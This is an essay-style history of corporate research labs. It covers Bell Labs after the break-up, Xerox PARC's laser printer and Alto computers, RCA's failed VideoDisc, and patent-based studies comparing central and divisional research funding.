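The two judgments are mostly about different people. Developers and systems engineers, who greatly outnumbered the researchers, did much of the work on the network, and they started from an operating company's problem. The manager was talking about research, and went on to complain that the physical sciences especially had little effect on the company. Around 1964, for example, Philip Anderson and Paul Richards were confirming a link between superfluidity, the frictionless flow of very cold liquids, and superconductivity. This was important physics, but it had no obvious use for a telephone company.

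The transistor does not fit this division, because it came from physicists and became standard in telephone service during Kelly's presidency. Nelson estimates that only about thirteen people played a major role in its discovery. The average physicist at Bell Labs may well have had almost no effect on AT&T's business, even though those thirteen or so had a large one. Cutting the physics department would probably have done AT&T no noticeable harm for years, but it might have prevented another invention as important as the transistor.

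Even the transistor did less for AT&T than for other companies. Nelson thought its main effect was on products that would have cost too much without it, such as compact computers, and AT&T could not enter the computer business after 1956. So the manager's statement is more plausible as a claim about what AT&T gained than as one about what the research achieved.

AT&T also missed some opportunities in its own field. Bell Labs managers saw no value in the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. According to Riordan's *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip* (2006), Morton failed to recognize the potential of microchips, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon, and this greatly harmed AT&T. Riordan attributes the mistake partly to Morton's aggressive style, which kept colleagues from challenging him when he was wrong. Morton had earlier made the transistor a reliable product, so Pierce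 was probably right to worry about how much the Labs depended on a few leaders.

### After the monopoly

The government sued again in 1974, and the settlement broke up the Bell System in 1984. AT&T gave up its local operating companies, which were then free to buy equipment from other suppliers. In the early 1980s Bell Labs had about 25,000 employees and an annual budget of $2 billion. A former scientist remembered the old attitude as "Do what you want to do, and we won't bother you." By the 1990s AT&T expected the Labs to contribute to short-term profits, and the Labs cut back fundamental science in favor of applied projects.

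In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business, together with Bell Labs, as Lucent Technologies. The manager who had called the effect of research on AT&T minor found this "a very exciting time". Lucent manufactured devices, so the physicists' work was suddenly relevant to their employer, and their influence grew without their needing to change their research. At the end of the decade MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* described a "remarkable resurgence" and a laboratory that was smarter about business than it had been for decades.

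The recovery did not last. Lucent set the laboratory's budget as a percentage of revenue, and revenue began to fall every year. The manager said people there had not realized at first that the budget was tied to revenue. By 2003 the Labs had cut its staff by about a third. Anderson and Butler interviewed eight Lucent physicists that year. By January 2009, five of them had moved to other jobs and one had retired. Lucent had merged with the French company Alcatel by then, and Bell Labs now belongs to Nokia.

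When a laboratory's budget is a fixed share of sales, a fall in sales can cut the money for researchers by a larger percentage. Suppose a company with sales of $2 billion gives its laboratory 1 percent, or $20 million, and $8 million of that goes to buildings and equipment. If sales fall by 30 percent, the laboratory gets $14 million. The buildings and equipment still cost $8 million, so the money for researchers drops by half, from $12 million to $6 million.

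The same rule would have done little harm at the old AT&T, where revenue was fairly steady. Pierce pointed out in 1975 that selling a service supports research better than manufacturing does, because a manufacturer's markets and revenues fluctuate.

### What another company could copy

The monopoly gave Bell Labs time to develop ideas over decades. Its engineers first described a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s, after technical and regulatory delays. Few companies with competitors would have waited that long, though a competitor might have built the network sooner.

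Companies usually have less reason to do research when rivals can use their results. But when a 1956 decree made AT&T give its patents away, Bell Labs only modestly reduced its own work building on them. Watzinger and colleagues think this was most likely because regulation set AT&T's rate of return. The decree did push the Labs' research further toward telecommunications.

Moving research into products was also easier because the operating companies had to buy Western Electric's equipment. Part of the Labs' influence on the network therefore came from the lack of any other supplier. A laboratory whose company's divisions can buy from outsiders has to be more persuasive or do better work.

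A monopoly alone was not enough to produce Bell Labs. Many other telephone companies around the world were also monopolies, but Gertner notes that they did not do this kind of research. AT&T's managers chose to spend money on it. During the Depression, when most universities and companies could not afford to hire, Kelly traveled the country recruiting scientists, including Shockley. AT&T was also building a new kind of network, which constantly gave its researchers interesting problems. John Mayo, a later president of the Labs, told Gertner that people could only speculate about why Kelly's generation had invested so much in "the unknown".

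The effect of the break-up is hard to isolate because GE, IBM and Kodak also moved away from long-range research in the 1980s and 1990s. Still, Lucent's short recovery suggests that tying research more closely to products cannot make up for falling revenue.

A technology company could copy much of Kelly's organization by putting a development group next to its researchers, employing systems engineers who understand both the science and the customers, and finishing its designs at the factory. But it could not reproduce the monopoly's decades of steady revenue or its captive customers. A company with one very profitable product can come close for a while, as Xerox did when it used copier profits to pay for computer research.

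## Xerox PARC: one invention that reached the market and one that did not

Xerox's first major success, the 914 copier, cost about $2,000 to manufacture at a time when a typical office copying machine sold for $300. A consulting firm told IBM in 1959 that the 914 had no future in offices. Haloid, the small company that later renamed itself Xerox, released it anyway and leased it instead of selling it. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002), in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, give the terms as $95 a month plus 4 cents for each copy after the first 2,000. Customers made about 2,000 copies a day. At that rate, a customer would have paid about $1,600 over 20 working days, nearly all of it for extra copies. By 1972 Xerox had revenue of $2.5 billion, and its managers had learned to judge a machine by how many pages people would run through it.

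Growth in copier revenue began to flatten at the end of the 1960s, so the chief executive, Peter McColough, took Xerox into computers. In 1969 it bought the computer manufacturer Scientific Data Systems (SDS) for about a billion dollars. Jack Goldman, the senior vice president for research and development, recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) that he told McColough a company in the computer business needed a computer laboratory. Xerox opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. Its mission was to develop "the architecture of information", though neither McColough nor his speechwriter had a specific definition of the phrase.

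### A laboratory far from the copiers

PARC answered to Goldman at the head office, so no product division set its goals. He hired George Pake, a physicist and university provost, to run it, and put it within bicycling distance of Stanford University. The copier engineers were on the other side of the country, around Rochester, New York. The head office also funded PARC, and Alan Kay, who led one of the computer groups, called this "10 years of blank-check funding". Managers did not assign projects, so a researcher who wanted to build something had to persuade colleagues to help.

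The researchers' first big request put them in conflict with SDS, Xerox's computer division. They wanted a PDP-10, a computer made by SDS's rival Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), but Xerox offered them an SDS machine instead. They estimated that writing a good operating system for the SDS machine would take three years, while building their own version of the PDP-10 would take one, so they built their own. They could hardly have done that if their laboratory had depended on SDS for its money. Xerox stopped making computers when it closed SDS in 1975, while PARC was still designing them.

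In 1971 Goldman asked PARC's staff for regular reports so that the rest of Xerox could find out what they were doing. A man who worked at Stanford and had come to the meeting with friends suggested a computer system that would let readers choose between a summary and the full version, and Goldman praised the idea. PARC was evidently more accessible to people at Stanford than to Xerox staff in Rochester.

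### The laser printer, from Webster to the 9700

The laser printer began among Xerox's copier engineers. An ordinary copier reflects light off the original onto an electrically charged drum. The light removes the charge wherever the page is white, and a black powder called toner sticks to the rest. Gary Starkweather, an optical engineer at the company's laboratory in Webster, near Rochester, wanted to draw the page on the drum with a laser so that the machine could print a document that existed only in a computer. In 1967 he fitted a laser scanner to a 914 copier.

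In *Birth of the laser print*, a talk at the Computer History Museum, Starkweather (1997) recalled getting "a lot of flack" because his project did not look like a copier. The project also faced a financial objection, because Xerox had built 700 units of an earlier electronic printer that used a spinning glass drum, and a laser printer would make them obsolete.

Accounts of how Starkweather moved from Rochester to PARC differ slightly, though both could easily be true. Starkweather remembered reading about PARC in the company newsletter and calling to ask about it. Goldman remembered a vice president, George White, telling him that nobody in Rochester would listen to Starkweather and that Goldman should take him to Palo Alto. By 1971 Starkweather had a printer running at PARC, where other researchers were drawing documents on screens and had no good way to print them.

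Starkweather's design swept the laser beam across the drum with a spinning, many-sided mirror. The sides had to line up so exactly that a suitable mirror cost about $10,000, too much for a product. He found that a $5 cylindrical lens, ordered from a catalog, would correct the errors of a mirror costing about $50. He also kept the copier's drum material and toner, because developing new ones would have added expense for no benefit.

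Xerox had a working laser printer but passed up an early chance to sell it. In 1972 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research center, asked for bids on five laser printers, and Goldman could not get permission to bid. Xerox might have lost $150,000 over the life of the contract if the printers broke down as often as the copiers they were based on, although early evidence showed that printing wore the machines much less than copying did. That same year, Kay had about $250,000 set aside for computer hardware at PARC. Xerox would spend more on an experiment than it would risk on a first customer, probably because the executive who turned down the bid would have had to answer for any loss, while nobody expected Kay to make a profit.

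In 1974 a committee in Rochester had to choose the technology for Xerox's computer printer. The rival to Starkweather's design projected characters onto the drum from a cathode-ray tube, the kind used in old televisions. According to Starkweather, about 30 people in Rochester worked on that project, while he had two or three. He proposed a contest in which both machines would print the same pages, including a sheet of graph paper. The cathode-ray machine could not draw a proper right angle.

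Goldman told a more dramatic story. A week before the decision, with the committee leaning toward the tube, he commandeered a company plane on a Monday evening and took the vice presidents for planning and marketing to Palo Alto, where they watched the laser printer work that night. The committee chose the laser. Each man's story makes his own contribution decisive, but both could have helped. The contest would have shown which machine was better, and the flight ensured that two people with influence over the decision saw the laser printer working.

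Xerox launched the laser printer, the 9700, in 1977. It combined a fast new copier, the 9200, with a laser scanner, and it printed two pages a second. Under the business plan, each machine had to print 300,000 pages a month to break even, which is about 42 hours of continuous printing. Once Xerox had dealt with a spate of laser failures, customers averaged 1.5 million pages a month.

The printer could have come out sooner and cheaper. A group at PARC bought old Model 7000 copiers for $700 each, replaced their optics with lasers, and supplied about 35 of the resulting printers to universities and other parts of Xerox. Customers had returned some 25,000 of these copiers, and Starkweather's colleagues proposed refurbishing them for one or two thousand dollars each and selling them as printers. Xerox insisted on the new model and scrapped the old copiers.

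### The Alto and the Star

The Alto came from the researchers' own wish for better computers. In September 1972 Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker asked Kay whether he had any money and offered to build him a machine with it. Thacker and Ed McCreight started work in November and had a prototype running by April 1973. Each user had his own Alto, at a time when most people shared a large computer. Its screen could show text and pictures, which the user could point at with a mouse. A cable network called Ethernet connected it to other Altos and to Starkweather's printer.

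About 200 Altos were in daily use at PARC and in other Xerox divisions by the end of 1976. Xerox eventually built thousands and gave many away, but sold none, according to the Computer History Museum's *Alto computer*.

PARC proposed a version of the Alto for mass production, the Alto III, which Kay said Xerox rejected on August 18, 1976. However, in a mailing-list message quoted by a correspondent named Curt, Al Kossow wrote that he had never come across any document mentioning an Alto III. The proposal may have had another name, or Kay may have remembered a less formal refusal. Either way, Xerox did not put the Alto on sale.

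Until 1976 Xerox also had no organization for turning PARC's prototypes into products. Bell Labs had set up a development group for the transistor soon after the first one worked, but at PARC, the researcher Warren Teitelman said, people "assumed that someone was going to pick it up." In 1976 Xerox gave the work to a separate group, the Systems Development Division. Meanwhile, Xerox's Office Products Division in Dallas was selling a stand-alone word processor, and resistance from corporate executives delayed products based on PARC's more advanced machines.

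In 1977 PARC's researchers demonstrated their computers and printers in Boca Raton, Florida, at a meeting of Xerox managers from around the world. They rehearsed on a Hollywood sound stage and rented an air-conditioning truck to keep the machines cool. Goldman thought that the demonstration won the audience over, but that the company still could not get the machines to market.

The researcher Larry Tesler spent a year flying around the country to show executives the Notetaker, a portable computer that PARC built in 1978. They promised to buy 20,000 if he would just talk to somebody in Virginia, and then to somebody in Connecticut. Nobody he met turned it down outright, but none of them had the authority or the inclination to approve it alone.

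In 1981, Xerox released the Star, which finally brought many of PARC's ideas to customers. One workstation cost $16,995. With the network equipment and a shared printer, a system for three people cost more than $100,000, about twice the price of the workstations alone. Customers had to buy the whole system from Xerox and could not add other companies' equipment or software. IBM introduced its first personal computer the same year. Other manufacturers copied IBM's design, and Xerox never became a major computer maker.

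### Why Xerox could sell the printer

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom attribute the difference to Xerox's business model, meaning what it offered customers, how they paid and how the company delivered it. Xerox sold to large companies and government offices through its own salespeople, serviced the machines itself, and made most of its profit after installation. A fast printer suited this model well because the same customers wanted it, the machine was mostly a copier that Xerox already knew how to build and repair, and heavy use brought in more money.

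Xerox sold the Star in much the same way and to the same large companies, but the approach worked badly. Customers could try a 914 copier for $95 a month and return it on 15 days' notice, so Haloid had carried most of the risk that nobody would need it. The Star's first buyers, however, had to pay for a new kind of office before they knew whether it would suit them. Xerox also couldn't charge for the workstation by the copy, though the Star's printer might produce plenty of pages.

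This explanation is persuasive about the Star but less so about the years before 1977. The laser printer suited the copier business from the beginning, yet Xerox nearly chose the cathode-ray tube instead. The printer also had the support of a vice president who would fly two colleagues across the country to see it, and a single committee could approve it. Goldman supported the computers too, but no comparable decision could bring them to market, because Xerox would have had to create a computer business just after closing one.

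Persistence like Goldman's helps a company only if the product is good. RCA's researchers were just as determined to sell the VideoDisc, a home video player that lost the company a great deal of money.

The business model that made the 9700 a success also limited what Xerox later did with the technology. A desktop printer would never produce 300,000 pages a month, so by Xerox's usual test it was hardly worth making. Starkweather and his colleagues had been worrying about IBM and Kodak, but by 1997, he said, Hewlett-Packard had two-thirds of the market for slower laser printers, using technology from the Japanese company Canon.

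### Did Xerox ignore its own inventions?

In the popular account, Xerox invented the modern office and let other companies take its ideas. The best-known episode is Steve Jobs's visit in 1979, after which Apple built the Lisa and the Macintosh, with windows and a mouse. People have since told a similar story about Google, which was slow to build products on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

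IEEE Spectrum concluded that profits from the laser printer had repaid Xerox's investment in PARC's first decade "with interest". That is a good result for ten years of open-ended research, even if Xerox wasted everything else. Xerox also spent years developing PARC's computer research into the Star, which it then sold, but it was late and had chosen a product that few customers could afford.

Several of the engineers were less critical of Xerox than popular accounts are. Kay pointed out that the company had never promised to make products from PARC's work. He also blamed the researchers. They had planned to replace the Altos after three years with machines ten times as fast, but when Xerox refused to manufacture the Alto, they kept working with it and tried to turn their old projects into products. One of Xerox's development groups was supposed to build their next major computer, the Dorado,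 but it dropped out. PARC had to build the machine itself, and the Dorado arrived only in 1979. Because no one took over its finished work, the laboratory had less time for new research.

Other engineers were angrier. Jim Mitchell remembered how frustrating it was to see the Lisa come out when PARC had better prototypes. Tesler decided to leave after meeting engineers from Apple and realizing that PARC did not employ all the good people in the field. Kay, Tesler and several others left in 1980 and 1981, and most of the other well-known computer researchers followed by mid-1984. Some wanted a change after ten years, so not every departure is evidence against Xerox.

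Xconomy's *PARC Fires Back at New Yorker, Claiming Old Apple Legend Misses Point* (2011) describes how three PARC staff members defended the laboratory's record on different grounds. Replying to a New Yorker article that year, they argued that a laboratory has to invent many things like the Alto before it finds a profitable one like the laser printer. They are right that most research will not make money, but the Alto is an odd example of failure because it worked, and other companies made a great deal of money from similar machines. The laser printer would also have been much less impressive without Altos to create the documents.

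### Research that left Xerox

Xerox's spin-off companies give a better idea of what it lost. Henry Chesbrough, a business scholar, identified 35 from the 20 years beginning in 1979. He counted a company only if it was a new legal entity separate from Xerox, it used technology that a Xerox research center had worked on for at least a year, and at least one Xerox researcher had left with the technology. The list excludes people who took their knowledge to existing companies, such as Tesler, who went to Apple, and Charles Simonyi, who went to Microsoft, so it understates how much left Xerox.

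In *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, Chesbrough (2003) found that spin-offs tended to do worse when Xerox's initial share in them was larger. He attributed this to how Xerox managed the spin-offs, not to the shareholding itself. Spin-offs with a higher proportion of venture capitalists on their boards performed better financially, and those with a Xerox insider as chief executive performed worse. His interviews suggested that under Xerox's management, spin-offs looked for customers close to Xerox's existing business, while outside investors encouraged them to look beyond it.

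Thirty-five companies are a small sample. Venture capitalists also try to pick winners, so they may have joined the boards of companies that would have done well anyway. The individual histories make Chesbrough's explanation more plausible, but he and Rosenbloom chose six of them for variety and did not intend them to be representative.

Robert Metcalfe, one of Ethernet's inventors, left PARC in January 1979 and founded 3Com. Xerox licensed him its four Ethernet patents for $1,000 because it wanted DEC's help in making Ethernet a common standard, so that DEC computers would work with Xerox printers. 3Com did best with network cards for IBM personal computers, which it sold through independent dealers, while Xerox preferred to sell complete systems through its own sales force.

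John Warnock and Charles Geschke spent more than a year trying to persuade Xerox to make Interpress, its software for describing printed pages, an open standard. The head of the printing division could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. Warnock and Geschke left and founded Adobe, where they initially planned to sell a complete publishing system with its own computers and printers. Steve Jobs wanted only their software, PostScript. They refused at first, then agreed to license it to him, and it became a standard for printers made by many companies.

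Metaphor kept closer to Xerox's approach, selling its database software with its own hardware through its own sales force. One of its founders was David Liddle, who had led the development of the Star. IBM bought Metaphor in 1991 for less than investors had put into it. Liddle maintained that he had to sell the hardware and software together because the industry did not yet have the standards that would have let him sell the software separately. Adobe found a way around a similar problem, though it had the advantage of a persistent customer in Jobs.

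In June 2000 the stock market valued 3Com at about $17 billion, Adobe at more than $15 billion and Xerox at about $13 billion. These figures come from near the peak of the internet stock boom, and they don't measure money that Xerox threw away, because Ethernet and Interpress would probably have remained parts of Xerox's own systems if they had stayed inside the company. Digital Tonto's *We need to rethink the myth of Macintosh and Xerox PARC* quotes a passage in which Chesbrough compared the young spin-offs to "ugly ducklings" whose success hardly anyone could have foreseen.

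Xerox could still have kept a larger share of what they earned, as it later did with Documentum, a company it helped set up in 1990 to manage large collections of business documents. The founders spent six months studying PARC's technology and visiting customers, and concluded that the product had to run on computers the customers already owned. This meant rewriting PARC's software from scratch. When Documentum went public in 1996, its market value on the first day was $323 million, and Xerox's stake of more than 30 percent was worth roughly $100 million. Xerox's investment evidently did not hold the company back when the founders were free to choose a product that did not require Xerox's machines.

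### PARC leaves Xerox

For more than 30 years, PARC was a cost center, a unit that spends money without having to earn any. In 2002 Xerox made it a wholly owned subsidiary with its own profit-and-loss account. Management Innovation eXchange's *Innovation as business* recounts that PARC first hoped its patent royalties would fund new research, much like an endowment. This failed, largely because licensing income was too unpredictable.

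PARC began doing research for outside clients while continuing to work for Xerox. Its researchers could now develop technologies that Xerox had no use for without resigning to start a company, but they had to find somebody willing to pay, as GE's researchers did under Robb. In 2023 Xerox donated PARC to SRI International, the nonprofit research institute a few miles away where Doug Engelbart had invented the mouse.

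## RCA: a laboratory that pushed its own product

PARC's researchers spent years trying to get Xerox to sell their computers. Researchers at RCA, the American radio and television company, had more success getting their company to sell the VideoDisc, a home video player. RCA launched it in 1981, although the division that made the player had wanted a different machine. The company abandoned it three years later.

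*The Business of Research* (Graham, 1986) draws on company files and more than forty interviews. Graham began in 1976, when nobody knew how the project would end, so most of her interviewees could not yet adjust their memories to fit the result. Her account of the launch is thinner and relies mainly on a few interviews and published sources.

### A laboratory that competitors helped pay for

General Electric created RCA in 1919, partly to hold the radio patents of several large companies. In the late 1920s RCA began to license these patents as a package. A manufacturer that wanted any of them had to pay for all of them, at first 7.5 percent of its radio sales, with a minimum of $100,000 a year. RCA's license income peaked at more than $7 million around 1930. Most other companies had little reason to do their own radio research because they could not earn back the cost. Graham writes that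 RCA was in effect "in the business of selling research".

David Sarnoff, who ran RCA from 1930 until the late 1960s, began funding its research centrally in 1934. Much of the money came from license fees, and RCA's own divisions paid an equivalent charge. This was like General Electric's levy, except that competitors paid it too.

A former vice president of RCA Laboratories, the central laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, describes the later arrangement in American Affairs' *Lessons from the Corporate Labs*. RCA earned much more from patents than it spent running the laboratory, whose staff had produced most of them, so people at RCA thought the laboratory paid for itself. The patent fees went to the company, though, and the laboratory's managers still had to defend their budget every year. They had a strong argument as long as other companies wanted RCA's patents.

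In 1958 an antitrust case ended package licensing of radio patents in the United States. RCA kept selling package licenses abroad, especially to Japanese manufacturers.

### What color television taught RCA

Color television gave the laboratory its high standing with Sarnoff, who visited every week at the height of the work and dined with the leading scientists. RCA's fully electronic system worked with existing black-and-white sets, unlike the system from the rival broadcaster CBS, which used spinning wheels. But at a demonstration in 1950, even Sarnoff admitted that the monkeys were green and the bananas blue. The regulators chose CBS's system. Sarnoff then gathered his researchers, congratulated them on their progress and gave them large bonus checks. In December 1953, the regulators approved a new standard close to RCA's.

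The industry sold only about 50,000 color sets at first, and RCA's main competitors withdrew theirs. RCA kept color television going almost alone until the early 1960s, when sales took off. By 1965 color television was a $3 billion industry and the mainstay of RCA's consumer electronics business. Anyone who had lived through this could reasonably conclude that RCA should ignore a few bad years if it believed in a product. The researchers also concluded that their next product should be cheap and simple.

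The divisions were less fond of the laboratory, which some of their staff called "the country club". Its share of RCA's research and development had fallen from 20 percent after the Second World War to 6 percent by 1964, but its share of the corporate research budget had not changed. James Hillier, who ran the laboratory, feared that the company would come to see it as dispensable. He said the rest of RCA would have to see it as "a life raft not an albatross." He expected television sales to slow by 1970 and wanted people to associate the next big product closely with the laboratory.

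Hillier had also lost faith that the divisions would take up new technology. He had good reason to doubt the division that made vacuum tubes, where signs read "Stamp Out Transistors".

### Four ways to watch a film at home

In 1964 the laboratory's directors decided to look for a cheap home video machine. Over the next few years, RCA worked on four main designs.

| Project | How it stored pictures | Who developed it | What happened to it |
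|---|---|---|---|
| VideoDisc (at first "Discpix") | In the grooves of a vinyl disc | RCA Laboratories | Launched in 1981 |
| Holotape | As holograms on plastic tape, read with a laser | RCA Laboratories | Shown to the press in 1969, nearly all funding cut for 1971 |
| Phototape | As tiny photographs | RCA Laboratories | Kept as a fallback in case CBS succeeded with film |
| Magtape | On magnetic tape, which could also record | Consumer Electronics Division | Dropped in 1975 |

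The laboratory spent years trying to build a videotape recorder, but Ampex, a small California company, brought out a professional one first, in 1956. According to Graham, this embarrassment affected how the laboratory later judged magnetic tape. Many of its researchers considered tape a "spent technology", and in 1965 its representatives told a company meeting that tape would always be too expensive for the mass market. They also preferred fields where a large staff of specialists could stay ahead of a few bright people at a company like Ampex.

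The disc did not look promising at first either. Thomas Stanley, a researcher at the laboratory, had calculated that a stylus could read pictures from a plain vinyl disc by sensing changes in capacitance, the relation between charge and voltage in two nearby conductors. By late 1966 his colleague Jon Clemens had concluded that a plain disc would not work. A metal coating would allow about ten minutes of video per side, but would be so expensive that the disc would lose its main advantage. Then in 1968 Stanley took over the laboratory's consumer electronics group, and his ally William Webster became head of the whole laboratory. Graham doubts that the disc would have lasted the decade without Stanley's protection. Stanley was at least right that the engineering problems could be solved, since the final disc needed no metal coating and played for an hour per side.

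In October 1968 Stanley gave the head office a comparison of the laboratory's three designs. His criteria were technical risk, development time, the cost of the player and of the disc or tape, and the advantage to RCA. He counted it in the disc's favor that RCA would own the technology. He did not list what customers wanted the machine to do. Soon afterward, RCA's marketing staff asked more than 100 consumers, who strongly preferred tape because it could record.

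The head office also showed poor judgment. In May 1969 Robert Sarnoff, who had succeeded his father, learned from *The Tonight Show* that NASA had chosen a Westinghouse color camera over RCA's for Apollo 11. The Westinghouse camera used CBS technology, and Sarnoff demanded to know what CBS would do next. His staff hurried to show the press an RCA home video machine before CBS could demonstrate a color version of its own. They chose Holotape because it could already produce pictures, although the laboratory's managers insisted that they still preferred the disc. At the demonstration that September, the color was barely visible and RCA had to simulate the sound. The company announced a price of $450, although the laboratory had earlier said that $550 was the lowest possible. By early 1971 one of the laboratory's managers expected about $750.

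In 1970 the Consumer Electronics Division in Indianapolis challenged the laboratory with a detailed study of what tape would cost. Webster openly disputed the study, and his opponents accused him of trying to keep its conclusions from senior managers. His opponents were hardly neutral, but the laboratory did try to limit work on tape. When RCA divided $2.2 million among its video projects for 1971, the laboratory objected to the share for tape. It also said it expected to use the division's tape engineers on the disc once they had finished their prototype.

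RCA left the computer business in 1971 and wrote off $250 million. About 40 percent of the laboratory's staff had been working on computers, and the VideoDisc gave many of them other work, so canceling it by then would have threatened jobs. The project also supported the laboratory's claim that RCA's future depended on research.

In 1975 the head office ended Magtape and moved many of its engineers to the VideoDisc. The division still wanted a tape machine, so in 1977 it began selling VHS recorders made by the Japanese company Matsushita. These recorders were the VideoDisc's main competitor, and RCA had been selling them for four years by the time the disc reached the shops.

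### Launch and withdrawal

In February 1981 RCA presented the VideoDisc by satellite to 14,000 distributors and dealers in 75 cities. The chairman, Edgar Griffiths, promised that RCA would stay in the business for this generation and the ones after it. The company had already invested more than $200 million. It predicted sales of 200,000 players in the first year and $7.5 billion in annual retail sales by 1990.

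The plan made some sense for people who wanted to buy films. A player cost $499 and a disc at most about $25, so a household could have a player and ten films for roughly $750. A tape recorder cost about $900 and a full-length film on tape about $100, so the same collection on tape cost about $1,900. But someone with a recorder did not need to buy films. For $1,000 they could have the machine and five blank tapes, which they could reuse to record whatever was on television. The VideoDisc could not record. Recorder prices then fell, and shops began renting out films on tape, so even people who did not care about recording had less reason to choose the disc.

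RCA stopped making players in 1984. The usual estimate of its total loss is about $580 million.

### Graham's two explanations

In her original account, Graham blamed the failure largely on rivalry inside RCA. Launching the VideoDisc required several divisions to cooperate, but some had their own video machines to promote. The laboratory added to the rivalry by insisting on technology that RCA owned, partly to protect its own funding. Other writers also criticized the company. In the company history *RCA*, Sobel (1986) describes "a generation of bungling, blunders, and missteps".

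About thirty years later, after studying several other corporate laboratories and working at PARC, Graham no longer thought RCA was entirely to blame. She gave more weight to antitrust policy, military funding and the way companies used patents. After the 1958 case, RCA depended more on license fees from Japan. The fees gave the laboratory a steady income that clearly came from its patents, whether or not RCA sold products based on them. They also discouraged RCA from selling consumer electronics abroad, where it would have competed with its own licensees.

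Graham also suspected that antitrust lawyers had encouraged large companies to grow by buying unrelated businesses. RCA bought companies that rented cars, made carpets and sold frozen food, and its new managers often knew little about research. Military contracts also widened the gap between laboratories and factories by bringing secrecy and more theoretical work. She suggested much of this tentatively because legal advice is confidential and many government records are still secret.

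The best evidence for her first explanation is how much people at RCA disagreed about tape. The laboratory wanted a disc and the Consumer Electronics Division wanted tape, although both faced the same antitrust laws and Japanese competitors. Conditions outside the company alone cannot explain that difference. The laboratory's interest in its own patents and its bad experience with Ampex can explain part of it.

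Her later explanation is better supported by what happened elsewhere. Xerox also lost control of important patents after an antitrust case, neglected its factories and struggled against Japanese competitors, even though its laboratory, PARC, had much less success than RCA Laboratories in promoting its products. Other companies failed at home video too, including CBS with a film system and Teldec, a German and British joint venture, with a disc player in Germany. RCA might therefore have lost money on home video even with an impartial laboratory. But RCA's antitrust case also helps explain why its laboratory was not impartial, because the case made foreign license fees more important.

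### Who should have judged the disc

A laboratory can give biased advice without anybody lying. Suppose the pump company's laboratory is comparing its own bubble sensor with one from an outside supplier. The supplier's sensor would earn the company $9 million and the laboratory's $6 million, but if the company buys from the supplier, it will no longer need the laboratory's forty sensor researchers. Their director will probably look hard for faults in the supplier's sensor and expect to fix the faults in his own. Each of these judgments may be easy to defend, but together they could lead the company to choose the laboratory's sensor and earn $3 million less.

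A group is a poor judge of a result if its budget depends on the company adopting it. RCA Laboratories had other income and projects, so its budget never depended wholly on the VideoDisc, but the disc had become its main argument that it was essential to the company. RCA needed its researchers to argue for the disc and someone else to decide whether they were right.

Such a person was hard to find. The marketing staff did not understand the technology well enough, and the division had its own machine to defend. Henry Ball, an engineer on a small head-office team, came closer. He spent four months in 1970 comparing tape machines, and his team then gave the division's tape project $500,000. But RCA's tape machine might not have beaten Sony's or Matsushita's either. If RCA had funded research by contract, as General Electric did, the division could have refused to pay for the disc, but it might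 also have refused to fund more valuable research.

The laboratory was often worth listening to. The former vice president recalls in American Affairs that in 1967 he took over a laser project nobody else wanted. He and a colleague cut the current the lasers needed by 90 percent, and an RCA division was selling them by 1969. The laboratory used a special fund to cover some of a division's early costs for a new product, so the division risked less of its own money.

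RCA's researchers also built early liquid crystal displays and hoped to make a television that could hang on the wall. Developing one would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The head office no longer wanted such large technical risks, so it licensed the technology to the Japanese company Sharp. The former vice president calls this the laboratory's biggest missed opportunity. He is not a neutral judge here either, but flat screens did eventually replace the picture tube.

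## What large-sample studies find about central and divisional research

Historians tend to write about laboratories that did something remarkable, such as inventing the transistor or losing large sums on a disc player. Most companies have less dramatic histories. Statistical studies can cover hundreds of them, but only with crude measures of what each company did. Most of these studies rely on patents, which are public, name their inventors and cite earlier patents.

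### Broader patents from central research

Argyres and Silverman (2004), in *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, compared 71 large American corporations by whether the head office or the divisions controlled the research budget. Companies with central research produced patents that drew on a wider range of technology and had more influence on later inventions, across more fields.

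The likely reason is that a division gains little from research that mostly helps other divisions. *The Organization of R&D in American Corporations* (Arora, Belenzon and Rios, 2011) quotes a DuPont research manager who said in 1933 that, in about ten years of work on rayon, researchers had only twice turned to anything beyond immediate manufacturing and selling problems.

Researchers usually measure a patent's breadth with a score called generality. To calculate it, they find the share of later citations that comes from each technical field, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from one. Suppose ten later patents cite the pump company's bubble sensor patent. If all ten are in one field, the score is 0. If five are in each of two fields, it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.5. If two are in each of five fields, it is 0.8. A high score means that inventors in many fields built on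 the sensor, but they may all have worked for other companies.

Argyres and Silverman compared different companies with each other, so they could not show what happens when one company changes its structure. *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation* (Argyres, Rios and Silverman, 2019) studies the effects of such changes by following the patents of 670 companies for 20 years. In surveys from the 1990s, 96 of these companies had reported how much of their research budget came from the head office. The rest were similar companies added for comparison.

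A shift from fully divisional to fully central funding was associated with an increase of about 18 percent in the generality of patents. The range of technology that the patents cited grew by about 8.5 percent. Inventors also began to patent with new collaborators, which explained between 13 and 18 percent of the change in the patents. The effects took about three years to show clearly.

Moving money the other way, from the head office to the divisions, had no clear effect, perhaps because researchers who already know each other keep working together after the budget changes. That explanation would fit Kashdan's warning that a company can rely for years on ideas from a laboratory it has broken up. But only seven companies moved substantially toward central funding and nine moved substantially away from it, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The study also assumed that companies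 outside the survey had never changed their funding at all.

### Subsidiaries, laboratories and market value

Arora, Belenzon and Rios covered far more companies, 1,290, with about 595,000 patents. They had no survey, so they inferred how each company organized its research from two features of its patents. The first was whether the parent company or a subsidiary owned the patent. Managers they interviewed said that a subsidiary usually owned the patents from projects it had run and paid for. The second was whether at least one inventor lived in the same metropolitan area as one of the company's corporate laboratories.

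Patents owned by parent companies cited scientific papers more often than subsidiaries' patents did, and were themselves cited more by later patents. The average company, whose subsidiaries owned about a third of its patents, spent about 10 percent less on R&D than a similar company whose parent owned them all, and produced about 5 percent fewer patents for what it spent. But its market value was about 8 percent higher, and its sales grew about one percentage point faster.

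Companies with a corporate laboratory also had market values about 14 percent higher. Arora and colleagues suggest that companies build laboratories when their technology offers many opportunities, and that investors are paying for those opportunities. Laboratories may then take on some projects that interest the researchers more than they help the company.

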